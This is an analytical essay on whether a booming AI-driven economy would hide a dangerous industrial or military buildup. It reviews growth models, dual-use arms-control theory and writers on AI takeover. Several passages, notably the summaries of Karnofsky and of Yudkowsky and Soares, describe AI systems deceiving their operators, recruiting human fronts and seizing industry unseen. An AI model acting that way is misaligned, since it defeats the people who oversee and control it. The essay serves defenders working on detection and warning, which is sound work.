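# Could a dangerous industrial buildup be recognised inside a booming AI-driven economy?

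## The argument that growth would hide a buildup

States have long watched one another's industry for signs of preparation for war. Weapons factories need steel, electricity, machine tools and workers, so a government that wants many more weapons must first obtain more of these. A buildup is an accumulation of machines, weapons, energy and factories large enough to threaten other states. Spotting one early gives neighbours time to rearm, negotiate, impose sanctions or strike first.

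AI gives this old problem a new form. AI systems may run factories and robots with little human labour, and investors may respond by rapidly expanding industry and power supply. A state preparing to use force, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, could then gather what it needs while appearing to take part in ordinary growth. Writers on AI risk have mostly raised this possibility as part of larger arguments about whether AI could overpower humanity.

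### The reassurance, and the case against it

People who doubt that an attack could come without warning usually point to how long it takes to build things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, puts the lead time for a new power plant or high-tech factory at around one to three years, not counting permits. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, an unusually fast case, took ten months. Robots may take longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. On these figures, an attacker who must build plants before building weapons gives everyone else at least several months, and probably years,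 to react. The warning time is the interval between the first recognisable sign of a buildup and the moment its owner can use it.

Much hangs on the word "recognisable". A building site is visible from the day the diggers arrive, but it starts the clock only if someone can tell that the plant is for war. The argument that growth would hide a buildup leaves the construction times alone and goes after this step:

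1. A boom in factories, robots and power supply is already under way.
2. A buildup needs the same inputs as the boom, because most of them are dual-use, meaning that they serve civilian and military purposes alike.
3. Observers judge by departure from a baseline, which is the level and growth of legitimate activity that they expect to see.
4. As the baseline rises, therefore, a buildup stands out less and later, and the warning time shrinks or disappears.

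Suppose, using invented numbers, that an actor needs 1,000 more machines than its commerce requires, and that observers cannot tell a surplus below 5 per cent of yearly output from ordinary variation. In a country that makes 10,000 machines a year, the actor can take 500 a year unnoticed and needs two years to get all 1,000. If output rises to 40,000, it can take 2,000 a year and needs six months. The time required is the number of machines needed divided by the product of yearly output and the share that goes unnoticed, so if output quadruples, the time falls to a quarter.

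That result assumes that the 5 per cent margin stays the same and that 1,000 machines remain enough. Observers with better data could narrow the margin, though they would then wrongly flag more legitimate sites as threats. A force is threatening only relative to what others have, so if rivals' defences grow fourfold along with the economy, the actor must build 4,000 machines, which again takes two years. The argument is strongest where defence grows more slowly than commerce. That is easy to imagine in a boom led by private firms, but a boom does not guarantee it.

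Observers can also look for threatening activity without relying on a baseline. They can look for a signature, an observable sign that separates threatening activity from ordinary activity. A delivery of military explosives to a toy factory is a signature because growth in toy production would not explain it. How well growth hides a buildup therefore depends on how many such signs the buildup must leave.

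### Concealed plants, diversion and conversion

A concealed plant is a weapons site hidden among many civilian ones, such as a workshop that makes drone warheads under a catering-equipment sign on an industrial estate of three hundred units. Growth makes the workshop harder to find by adding civilian units. Inspectors who visit fifty units a year at random have a one-in-six chance of reaching it on an estate of three hundred, and one in sixty on an estate of three thousand. They would not choose at random, though, because the workshop still has to take in explosives and dispose of the waste, and a tip-off from a delivery driver is more useful than a year of random visits.

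Diversion means taking part of a declared civilian output for a hidden purpose. A fertiliser works that reports 100,000 tonnes a year might send 1,000 to an explosives maker and write them off as spillage. The site is known and the product is a legitimate one, but the diversion is hidden within the accounts' margin of error. If the works doubles its output and auditors still tolerate a 1 per cent loss, it could divert twice as much without its accounts looking any more suspicious.

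Conversion, which turns civilian capacity to military use, is harder to think about because the actor need not hide any object. A courier firm's parcel drones could be carrying grenades a week later, given a new release mechanism and new software. Until then, the fleet is latent capacity, which someone could convert but nobody has. Observers may know exactly how many drones the firm owns, but they cannot see whether anyone intends to use them differently, and the warning time is only as long as the refit.

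*Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), by RethinkX, a group that forecasts technological disruption, makes the boldest case for conversion. RethinkX argues that a nation with millions of general-purpose robots in its economy already has a reserve force, because a software update can re-skill a robot, and a workforce that can change jobs in an afternoon can switch to military ones just as fast. But it concedes that combat use still requires weaponisation, hardening, and secure command and control. These need separate purchases and engineering work, which could take much longer than an afternoon. Conversion that fast is more plausible for duties that need no weapon. According to Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict research, most military robots will scout, clear mines and carry supplies, and a warehouse robot is already close to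 being able to carry supplies.

### States and AI systems as the hidden builder

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how AI and robots might speed up physical production, argues that if the expansion is fast, a nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world. It also argues that many routes to a takeover by AI involve new physical infrastructure under AI control.

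A state would mainly need to hide a buildup from foreign observers, since at home it has police, secrecy laws and a statistical office, and can order a car maker to change its product. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, describes scenarios in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone. In one of them, robots and cheap solar power let countries produce more of what they need at home, so they trade less and prepare more for war. The scenario does not deal with detection, but it would make a buildup easier to hide, because a country that imports little leaves few shipping and customs records for outsiders to read.

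An AI system has no territory and ordinarily cannot own anything, so it has to work through companies or people. It must deceive its own operators and the host government before it has to deceive foreign governments. But its operators may already have put it in charge of the machines and the accounts, which is more access than a foreign spy could expect to get.

Some builders would fit neither description. In another of the scenarios by Critch and Tsimerman, private robotics firms acquire fleets that mine and manufacture enough to reproduce themselves. The fleets can also defend the firms, but how well "remains ambiguous and hotly debated", and legislatures fail to agree on rules. Later the firms expand their fleets beyond what outside customers demand. That would be a usable signature if anyone could see the order books, because robots without customers need explaining. One firm then escapes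 detection by using its robots to build laboratory equipment for a bioweapons programme, a plain case of the concealed plant.

### Karnofsky, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Holden Karnofsky came close to the full argument in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes AI systems with roughly human abilities that coordinate against humanity, and asks how they could win. Much of their advantage would come from numbers. On his assumptions, whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. But humans could switch off the servers once the danger became obvious, so the AIs would need what he calls headquarters, places where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

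AIs would get these sites by recruiting human allies, through money, deception or threats, and having them buy or rent the property. The site would officially belong to a human, which Karnofsky thinks could make it very hard for authorities to detect the danger and respond. Alternatively, AIs could take over a company's own servers and appear to be doing profitable work. Even in a world with few AIs, an escaped system gathering computing power might look like a group of people renting servers for quantitative trading. Karnofsky grants that once a headquarters has grown, outsiders would see that AIs there were seeking autonomy and piling up resources, but the full scale and nature of the threat could stay ambiguous.

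That concession makes the essay more useful. In Karnofsky's story, authorities have some warning but fail to act because they cannot tell how bad things are. He answers the objection about warning signs similarly, noting that in civil wars and revolutions people can start fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. The main cover in his story is human names on the deeds, and an economic boom adds to it by making one more well-funded factory unremarkable. Karnofsky calls his account speculative and gives no case of an AI system doing any of this with physical facilities.

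The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the claim about shared inputs further. In answer to the question *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that an AI could rely on human infrastructure for as long as it needed to. It would take control of industrial machines that people have already built, use existing robots to build better robot factories and existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, and continue until it no longer needed anyone. If so, the early stages of the buildup would be civilian industry under the AI's control, though whether outsiders can seize civilian machines in this way is a question for security testing. The passage covers whether an AI could bootstrap itself, but not who would notice. New robot factories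 are large and have owners, planning files and power bills, so they would stand out unless wider industrial growth made them ordinary.

### Why cover might be unnecessary, or not enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, suggests that this whole discussion may come too late. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that it may well arrive before world economic growth speeds up. Advancing AI would cause both, but they may depend on different capabilities or follow after different delays. Raising world output takes years of deployment, while a hostile AI has only to neutralise its opponents. As a precedent, he notes that European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world growth picked up noticeably only around 1850.

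Kokotajlo does not claim certainty, and he warns against leaning on the analogy. He reports that Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, remained unconvinced, partly because AI products may have such short development cycles that they lift the economy months or years before much better systems exist. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI would have no boom to hide in, because none would have started, but it would manage without one. An AI that did need a large industrial base at that stage would have to build it while the economy was still changing slowly, so the buildup would stand out. His position is therefore bad for defenders only if a takeover needs little physical plant.

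*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of whether the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. It says the best time to intervene is before any AI system has gone through an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI research assistants. Factory monitoring would start after that time had passed.

People disagree about how much physical plant a takeover would need. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in 2025, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND reports that he and two colleagues found it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill every human being. Among the four things such an AI would need, he lists the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough. One of the few routes they did not rule out is producing a few hundred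 megatons of extremely potent greenhouse gases, which is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year. An industry on that scale would be hard to miss today but easier to miss in a far larger chemical sector. However, the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and anyone measuring the air could detect them without knowing where the factories were.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. One quick surrender to an army that had already invaded is weak evidence of how much force an AI would need. Still, an actor that wants control has far less to build, and so less to hide, than one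 that wants extinction.

Other critics hold that supply lines would make any takeover slow and visible. Robots, chips and power stations depend on mines, spare parts and repair crews all over the world, and an attacker that wrecked this system would soon lose its own electricity. Lee also points to unwritten knowledge. If every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, he thinks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the textbooks and machines intact. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that AI could sustain itself without people within twenty years. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten, because companies have strong reasons to train AI on the tasks involved, though she guesses that today's AI population still depends on tens of millions of people. *Understanding and Tracking Developments in Robotics* argues that progress in robots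 is worth following in its own right, since an AI that overthrows the people who maintain it undermines its own survival.

This is the strongest reply to the argument when the concern is AI systems. It is weaker when the concern is a state, which already has the miners and repair crews. The reply also assumes that people who can see a buildup would recognise it as dangerous. Anyone could watch robots spread through mines, fabs and power stations over twenty years, but for most of that time firms would be installing them for good commercial reasons, and nothing would show what the robots might later do.

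### What evidence would bear on each premise

Whether the boom has begun depends on what one counts. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany, according to Vision of Humanity. Some factories can already run without human labour, including a Chang'an car plant in Chongqing described by China-US Focus. Sales of humanoid robots are much lower. The two leading Chinese makers sold somewhat more than 5,000 each in 2025, and all American makers together sold fewer than 500. These figures each cover a single year, but the premise is about growth rates. Repeated counts of robots, with their cost and how often they break down, would be better evidence, and Lee names those as the figures that would change his mind. Cotra wants a map of every step in making and powering AI, showing how many people each still needs.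 Growth models can estimate how fast a robot-run economy might expand, but a boom confined to one country or a few industries would raise the baseline only there.

Parts lists and the time it takes to refit civilian plants are the main evidence on whether a buildup needs the same inputs as civilian growth. If armed drones need a fuse, an explosive or a radio that no civilian buyer wants, the premise fails for those items, and demand for them is a sign of a buildup. Wartime conversions of civilian plants and the current use of commercial drones in Ukraine are directly relevant cases.

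Whether observers really judge by departure from a baseline depends on the methods their agencies use. Economic growth doesn't affect an inspector's count of warheads or test of the air for a particular chemical, but it does affect an analyst's estimate of military spending from steel output. Past estimates of secret rearmament would show which kind of method prevailed and how large the errors were.

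The conclusion about warning time requires comparing how long observers took to recognise a buildup after its first sign with how long the defenders then needed to respond. Past cases can supply only part of this comparison. If warning fell from three years to one, a country that can respond in six months would still have time, but a country that needs two years to build a new arms plant would respond a year late.

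## Growth models: how fast a robot-run economy could expand

How well economic growth could hide a dangerous buildup depends on how fast industry could grow. Estimates range from a few per cent a year to a doubling every year.

### Input-output tables and the yearly doubling

The most detailed estimate uses input-output analysis, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their purchases every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables, the latest of which cover 2017. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military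 planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies it to an economy without human workers. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. He assumes no other new technology. The limit on growth is then how fast factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

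A toy version with invented numbers has one industry, which makes machines. Each dollar of yearly output requires a stock of machines worth 75 cents, uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of equipment. That leaves 45 cents. If the owners put all of it into new machines, the stock grows at a rate of 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6 a year, and doubles in about 14 months.

Binder does the same for 402 industries at once. Let *x* be the list of their outputs, and let *A*, *D* and *B* be tables giving the materials, the replacement of worn-out equipment and the stock of capital that each dollar of output requires. Then, if nobody consumes anything,

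*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *g* is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* that such an economy can sustain. The solution also gives the mix of industries that sustains it, which matters later.

In a model of a robot-run US economy, physical output doubles roughly every year, and tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there are no spare workers to staff new factories. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

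*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's series of technical posts behind the essay, adds the costs one at a time. Each row below includes the costs from the rows above it, and the months are calculated from his growth rates.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with today's shifts | Doubling time with round-the-clock staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
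| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| Some output consumed | 36 months | 26 months |

The essay gives rounder figures of well under two years with construction delays, and 20 months if people reinvest only half of output. The 20-month figure seems to leave out the delays and the costlier mines, so 26 months is probably fairer.

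He also writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly, but his own series suggests it would. With today's shifts, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots cost ten times as much and need ten times the computing. A tenfold rise is not an extreme case, since the estimate he uses for how much computing matches a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

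Other considerations shorten the doubling time. In the third part of the series, Binder lets production methods change to suit a robot economy and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from reviving old techniques. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed more workers and less machinery per ton than a modern one, which is an advantage once workers are cheap to build. Some comes from doing without offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs, which are also among the ordinary signs outsiders can use to judge what a factory does and how much.

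### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy is far from that mix, since machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of output and would need to reach 17.1 per cent. The second part of the series models the shift, keeping consumption at its present level and letting a planner choose where new investment goes.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start small. Electricity grows most slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. With today's shift patterns, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and again less than two years later. Round-the-clock operation cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays push it back to about four years. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions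 within a few years. Scrapping or reusing existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because most of the surplus is in things like housing.

A simpler calculation in the same post bears on concealment. In it, investors divert a slice of national income every year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if the slice is 13 per cent, and in about twelve if it is 0.1 per cent. Cutting the outside funding to less than a hundredth delays the doubling by only seven years, because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output. At Binder's growth rates, the sector funded at 0.1 per cent would be less than a twentieth the size of today's economy in its seventh year. Even a sector that size would be hard to hide, but the yearly payments into it would look trivial.

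### The Forethought estimate

Forethought estimated a similar doubling time by simpler means in 2025, in what it calls a rough research note. It expects three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through sensors they wear and advising them. Forethought guesses that better workers, better-run firms and former office staff moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, very small machines assemble almost anything and might double in days or weeks. Forethought bases that limit on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

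The estimate of about a year is for the start of the robot-factory stage and comes from two calculations. One compares manufacturing output with the capital used to produce it. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 from $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce its capital in about two years. (The note gives these figures in billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) Forethought then reduces this to a year or less by guessing that superhuman AI managers would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and the result depends heavily on that guess. The calculation also counts consumer goods such as shampoo and breakfast cereal as if they were capital, ignores wear, and omits the mines and power stations that a doubled manufacturing sector would need.

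The other calculation estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at a good worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. It might cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because a growing robot population needs new factories and building them in a hurry costs more. It then halves the figure on the assumption that AI replaces the human thinking that now goes into making a robot.

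Forethought is right to put less weight on this method, because payback depends on wages, and manual wages would fall as robots multiplied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does a similar calculation with a $50,000 job and adds that outside investors could make the robot stock grow faster than its own earnings allow, until the market saturates. Payback can also be much faster than growth. In Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes a year to double because the steel, power and buildings have to double too.

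Forethought's summary table also inverts both formulas, though the worked sums are correct. It divides yearly output by capital, but the doubling time is capital divided by yearly output. The main text puts the doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". The agreement with Binder is not an independent check, because Forethought thanks him for suggesting the first method.

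### The same pattern as rearmament

In Binder's fast-growing economy, the industries that gain share are the ones a government relies on when it rearms. Construction rises from 4.7 per cent of output to 19.5, primary metals such as steel from 0.6 to 6.7, and fabricated metal goods from 1.0 to 6.4, while the share of consumer goods and services falls. A state preparing for war produces much the same pattern in its national accounts when it diverts steel, machine tools and electricity from households. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, because prices would move as the economy changed. Still, an analyst who saw machinery's share of output rise sixteenfold would once have had good reason to suspect mobilisation, and in an automated economy that rise could happen with no military purpose.

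His transition model relies on a result that makes a dangerous buildup harder to recognise, though he doesn't apply it to weapons. According to the turnpike theorem, a planner with a long enough horizon should first build whichever mix of industries grows fastest, whatever the final product, and redirect production only near the end. A planner who wants shoes and one who wants artillery shells would therefore build the same machine shops and power stations for most of that time. The shell-maker might do nothing distinctive until the last year or two. This holds only for a planner who can wait. A state that expects an attack next spring has to make shells now, and so does one whose factories would be slow to switch.

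Unlike machine tools, weapons produce nothing, and accounts could record that difference. If a country puts 5 per cent of its investable surplus into weapons, its growth rate falls by 5 per cent. A doubling time of 12 months becomes about 12.6, and after five years the economy is about 16 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. But to notice the shortfall, an outsider would have to know how fast the economy would have grown without the weapons, and adding construction delays to Binder's calculation changes the doubling time by more than the weapons do.

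If the economy doubled every year and an actor could again hide 5 per cent of output, hidden output after four years would equal 80 per cent of everything produced today, because the economy would be 16 times its present size. It would pass today's total about four months later, when the economy had grown twentyfold. If the economy doubled every 20 months instead, reaching that point would take a little over seven years. Starting from today's economy, it would take longer than the yearly doubling implies. The estimate is roughly six to nine and a half years, not counting construction delays, if electricity stands in for the whole economy and Binder's transition figures are extended at his steady rates. The open sector would still be nineteen times as large as the hidden one.

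If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. If it doubles every 20 months, the leader produces about 2.3 times as much. A country can also fall behind by reinvesting less. Binder compares two equal economies that could each double in about ten months, and finds that if one reinvests everything and the other half, the first produces twice as much after two years. He expects a military buildup or a geopolitical race to drive saving very high, but firms competing for market share would also raise it, so a high savings rate would not show which of these was the cause.

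### Objections and replies

The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain with weak links. Every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. If robots can do everything in a steelworks except certify the welds, output is limited by how many welds people can certify. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs can do the certifying. If one task in twenty still needs humans, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of them, and he thinks engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. If production doubles every year, twentyfold growth takes a little over four years. His argument also assumes that people who used to do other jobs, such as accounting, can certify welds.

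Chips may be a tighter limit. In the comments on the first post of the series, one reader argued that the semiconductor industry is so complex, and its lead times so long, that extra spending might not speed it up enough. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required, but conceded that he had not looked into it in detail and that one of his larger sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck.

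Another reader asked who would buy all these goods. According to Binder's essay, bringing the whole world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. So for the first three doublings or so, a firm can explain almost any expansion by pointing to customers who want houses and cars. After that, the explanation becomes less plausible. One reply in the discussion was that arms races can absorb unlimited output, which is a reason to watch late growth more closely than early growth.

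Economists mostly do not forecast growth this fast. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP). They also asked about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can work in any factory. Economists gave this a 14 per cent chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent interval from 1 to 7 per cent.

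Binder argues that forecasting slow growth implicitly means forecasting that full automation will not happen. This fits some of the best-known estimates. Cunningham (2025) complains that the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, effectively assumes that AI gets no better. Binder's claim fits the survey poorly, because economists there assumed very capable robots and still expected modest growth. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

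However, the scenarios described what AI could do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting new systems in could delay its use. Many economists may accept that the robots could be that capable but doubt that they would be adopted quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists their reasons: electrification and the car took decades to raise productivity, power plants and robot factories take years to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Binder thinks slow adoption would only postpone the growth explosion, because taking on AI workers would be more like hiring skilled employees than adopting a new kind of vehicle. He admits that this is truer of software; a steelworks would still have to physically replace its furnaces.

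The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and refuses to convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. Machinery is now about 1 per cent of American output, so doubling it in a year would raise the total by only about one point. An economy could grow by 3.5 per cent while the industries most useful for a buildup grew many times faster, and the economists' forecast doesn't rule that out.

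Binder expects regulation to slow deployment but not stop it, because "someone would say yes" and the work would move to that state or country. That assumes governments cannot agree on a common limit, and whether they can depends partly on whether they could inspect one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more cautious, noting that factories, unlike fruit flies, need planning approval.

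*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, weighs nine such counterarguments and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is not yet justified. A forum post introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes the fair criticism that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

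### How far the boom has got

Binder himself wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems are not close to AGI and that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist. According to Forethought's 2025 count, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while in the models it doubles in about one year.

Humanoid robots have further to go. Forethought estimated in 2025 that fewer than 100,000 had ever been made, and the most numerous model was SoftBank's Pepper, a robot built for conversation. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimate Binder uses as a check on his own, thinks factories could make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged. World output in 2025 was perhaps 15,000, a rough guess based on the leading makers' sales. Reaching even 5 million by 2030 would then mean doubling output about every seven months, faster than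 the 10 to 16 months Epoch finds for mature kinds of robot. Humanoids still can't do most jobs unsupervised, which probably holds back sales more than price does. Unitree's child-sized G1 sells for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

Capital spending is a better indicator than robot counts because it would have to jump early. Private investment in the United States is about 18 per cent of GDP, and roughly 13 per cent of GDP goes into structures, equipment and housing. In Binder's transition model, the share of output saved passes 60 per cent by the second year if consumption does not grow, and stays around 40 per cent even if consumption grows quite fast.

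Data centres are a poorer gauge, although firms now spend much of their AI money on them. In Binder's model of a fast-growing economy, they account for only 0.5 per cent of output. He estimates that one server, drawing about 12 kilowatts, could replace some 130 workers. At that rate, servers replacing 100 million workers would draw about 9 gigawatts, the output of roughly nine large nuclear reactors, though his figure for the computing required could be far off in either direction. A country could therefore build data centres very fast without having begun to build an automated industry, and the computing for a large robot workforce could fit inside a data-centre boom with other causes.

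Electricity generation is the slowest of the important sectors to grow. On Binder's figures, an observer who waited for the power supply to double before accepting that a boom was under way would wait about four years. By then, the output of machinery and metals would have multiplied several times.

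## Theory: when military and civilian uses can be told apart

If fast growth would not by itself reveal a buildup, observers have to look at what the factories make and whether an army would want it. Political scientists studied a version of this question during the Cold War. In 1978 Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. A government that fears invasion buys tanks, its neighbour sees them and buys its own, and both end up poorer and more frightened, though neither wanted a war.

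Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether forces for defence look different from forces for attack. States always live without a world government above them, but Charles Glaser points out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that these two conditions change with time and place, so rivalry is more dangerous in some periods than in others.

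Forts and fixed guns cannot be used to invade another country, so a state that relied on them could be secure without frightening its neighbours, who would have warning if it started buying other weapons. If defensive and offensive forces look alike, a peaceful state buys the same weapons as an aggressor would, and its purchases cannot reassure anyone.

Jervis said the purchases would give warning only if the buyer could not disguise them and they took a fair amount of time. The first condition would fail if economic growth hid a buildup. He also noted that governments find a new railway more alarming if it has no commercial use, since only an army could want it. In an industrial boom, almost any railway would have a plausible commercial use.

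Jervis thought that when offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a state's neighbours could still learn something from how much it spends on arms, though a frightened state may spend as much as an aggressive one. This helps with tanks, which every government counts as arms, but not with parcel drones, which can be counted as civilian goods.

### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) defines distinguishability as how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether makers develop and produce the two versions in the same way, how the owner deploys it, and how fast someone could convert it. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships because they carry armour and large guns and are built by different methods. Military and civilian uses of biotechnology are hard to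 tell apart, partly because some lethal agents with peaceful uses are microscopic.

The theory's other dimension is integration, which measures how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. Nuclear technology scores low because, although bombs and electricity are both important, it has few other uses and is mostly kept at separate, guarded sites.

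Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones but keep civilian ones. Each must check that the other's civilian factories are not secretly making armed drones. Because the two kinds of drone look alike and a satellite shows only a factory's roof, the agreement needs inspectors on the factory floor. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), each side must collect more information.

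But an inspector on the factory floor also sees things unrelated to the ban, such as how the firm builds its power systems, how many drones it could make in a war, and which building a bomber should hit. The more technology weapons and civilian products share, the more a visit reveals, so a state may refuse inspection even if it is complying. High integration thus makes it riskier to share the information that low distinguishability makes necessary. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

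### Twenty-four technologies

To test this, they listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era and found 24. They graded each as high or low on both dimensions, and when a technology's features pointed to different grades, they judged which features mattered more. They graded military and civilian integration separately. Chemical technology counts as niche because armies gave it a narrow role, although the chemical industry is widespread. Because some technologies changed grade over time, there are 29 cases in total.

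| Combination | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology from 1957 to 1970 | Agreements, with little trouble over telling civilian from military |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology and rockets before 1970 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
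| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Limits in many cases, checked from a distance or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 | Nothing except the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems |

The rocket and satellite cases are better evidence than the totals, because in each the technology changed while the negotiating states stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their ballistic missiles. Soviet space launches used the same boosters and pads as the missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still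 flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the difference to the rockets themselves.

Military and civilian uses of space technology became harder to tell apart. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because the Americans were confident that they could recognise one. During the 1970s spacecraft learned to dock with each other, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted to include the Space Shuttle among the banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. Bad relations alone don't explain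 the failure, since the same governments signed a missile treaty with intrusive inspections in 1987.

The wider data set is weaker evidence. Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory and also assigned the grades, and the most favourable group has only two members. The dead zone includes motor vehicles, but governments would probably not want a treaty on lorries even if inspection were easy.

The study's exclusions matter more for the question of a hidden buildup. It leaves out components, supporting technologies such as electricity, and the means of production. According to the study, most of these would have been graded as widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and no agreements limit them, so including them would have made the theory look better supported. States have little to gain from restraining them, which is a good reason to leave them out of a study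 of treaties. But anyone building up in secret needs machine tools, robots and power stations first.

### 3D printing and general-purpose AI

Volpe had looked more directly at production in a 2019 study of how 3D printing might affect the spread of nuclear weapons. A 3D printer builds a part in layers from a digital file. A visitor to a conventional factory can learn a lot from its moulds and special tools, but a printer looks the same whether it has made a bracket or a weapon part. The designs can be emailed, bypassing the customs officers who enforce export controls. A weapons programme could therefore work in plain sight instead of hiding at a remote site that would itself look suspicious.

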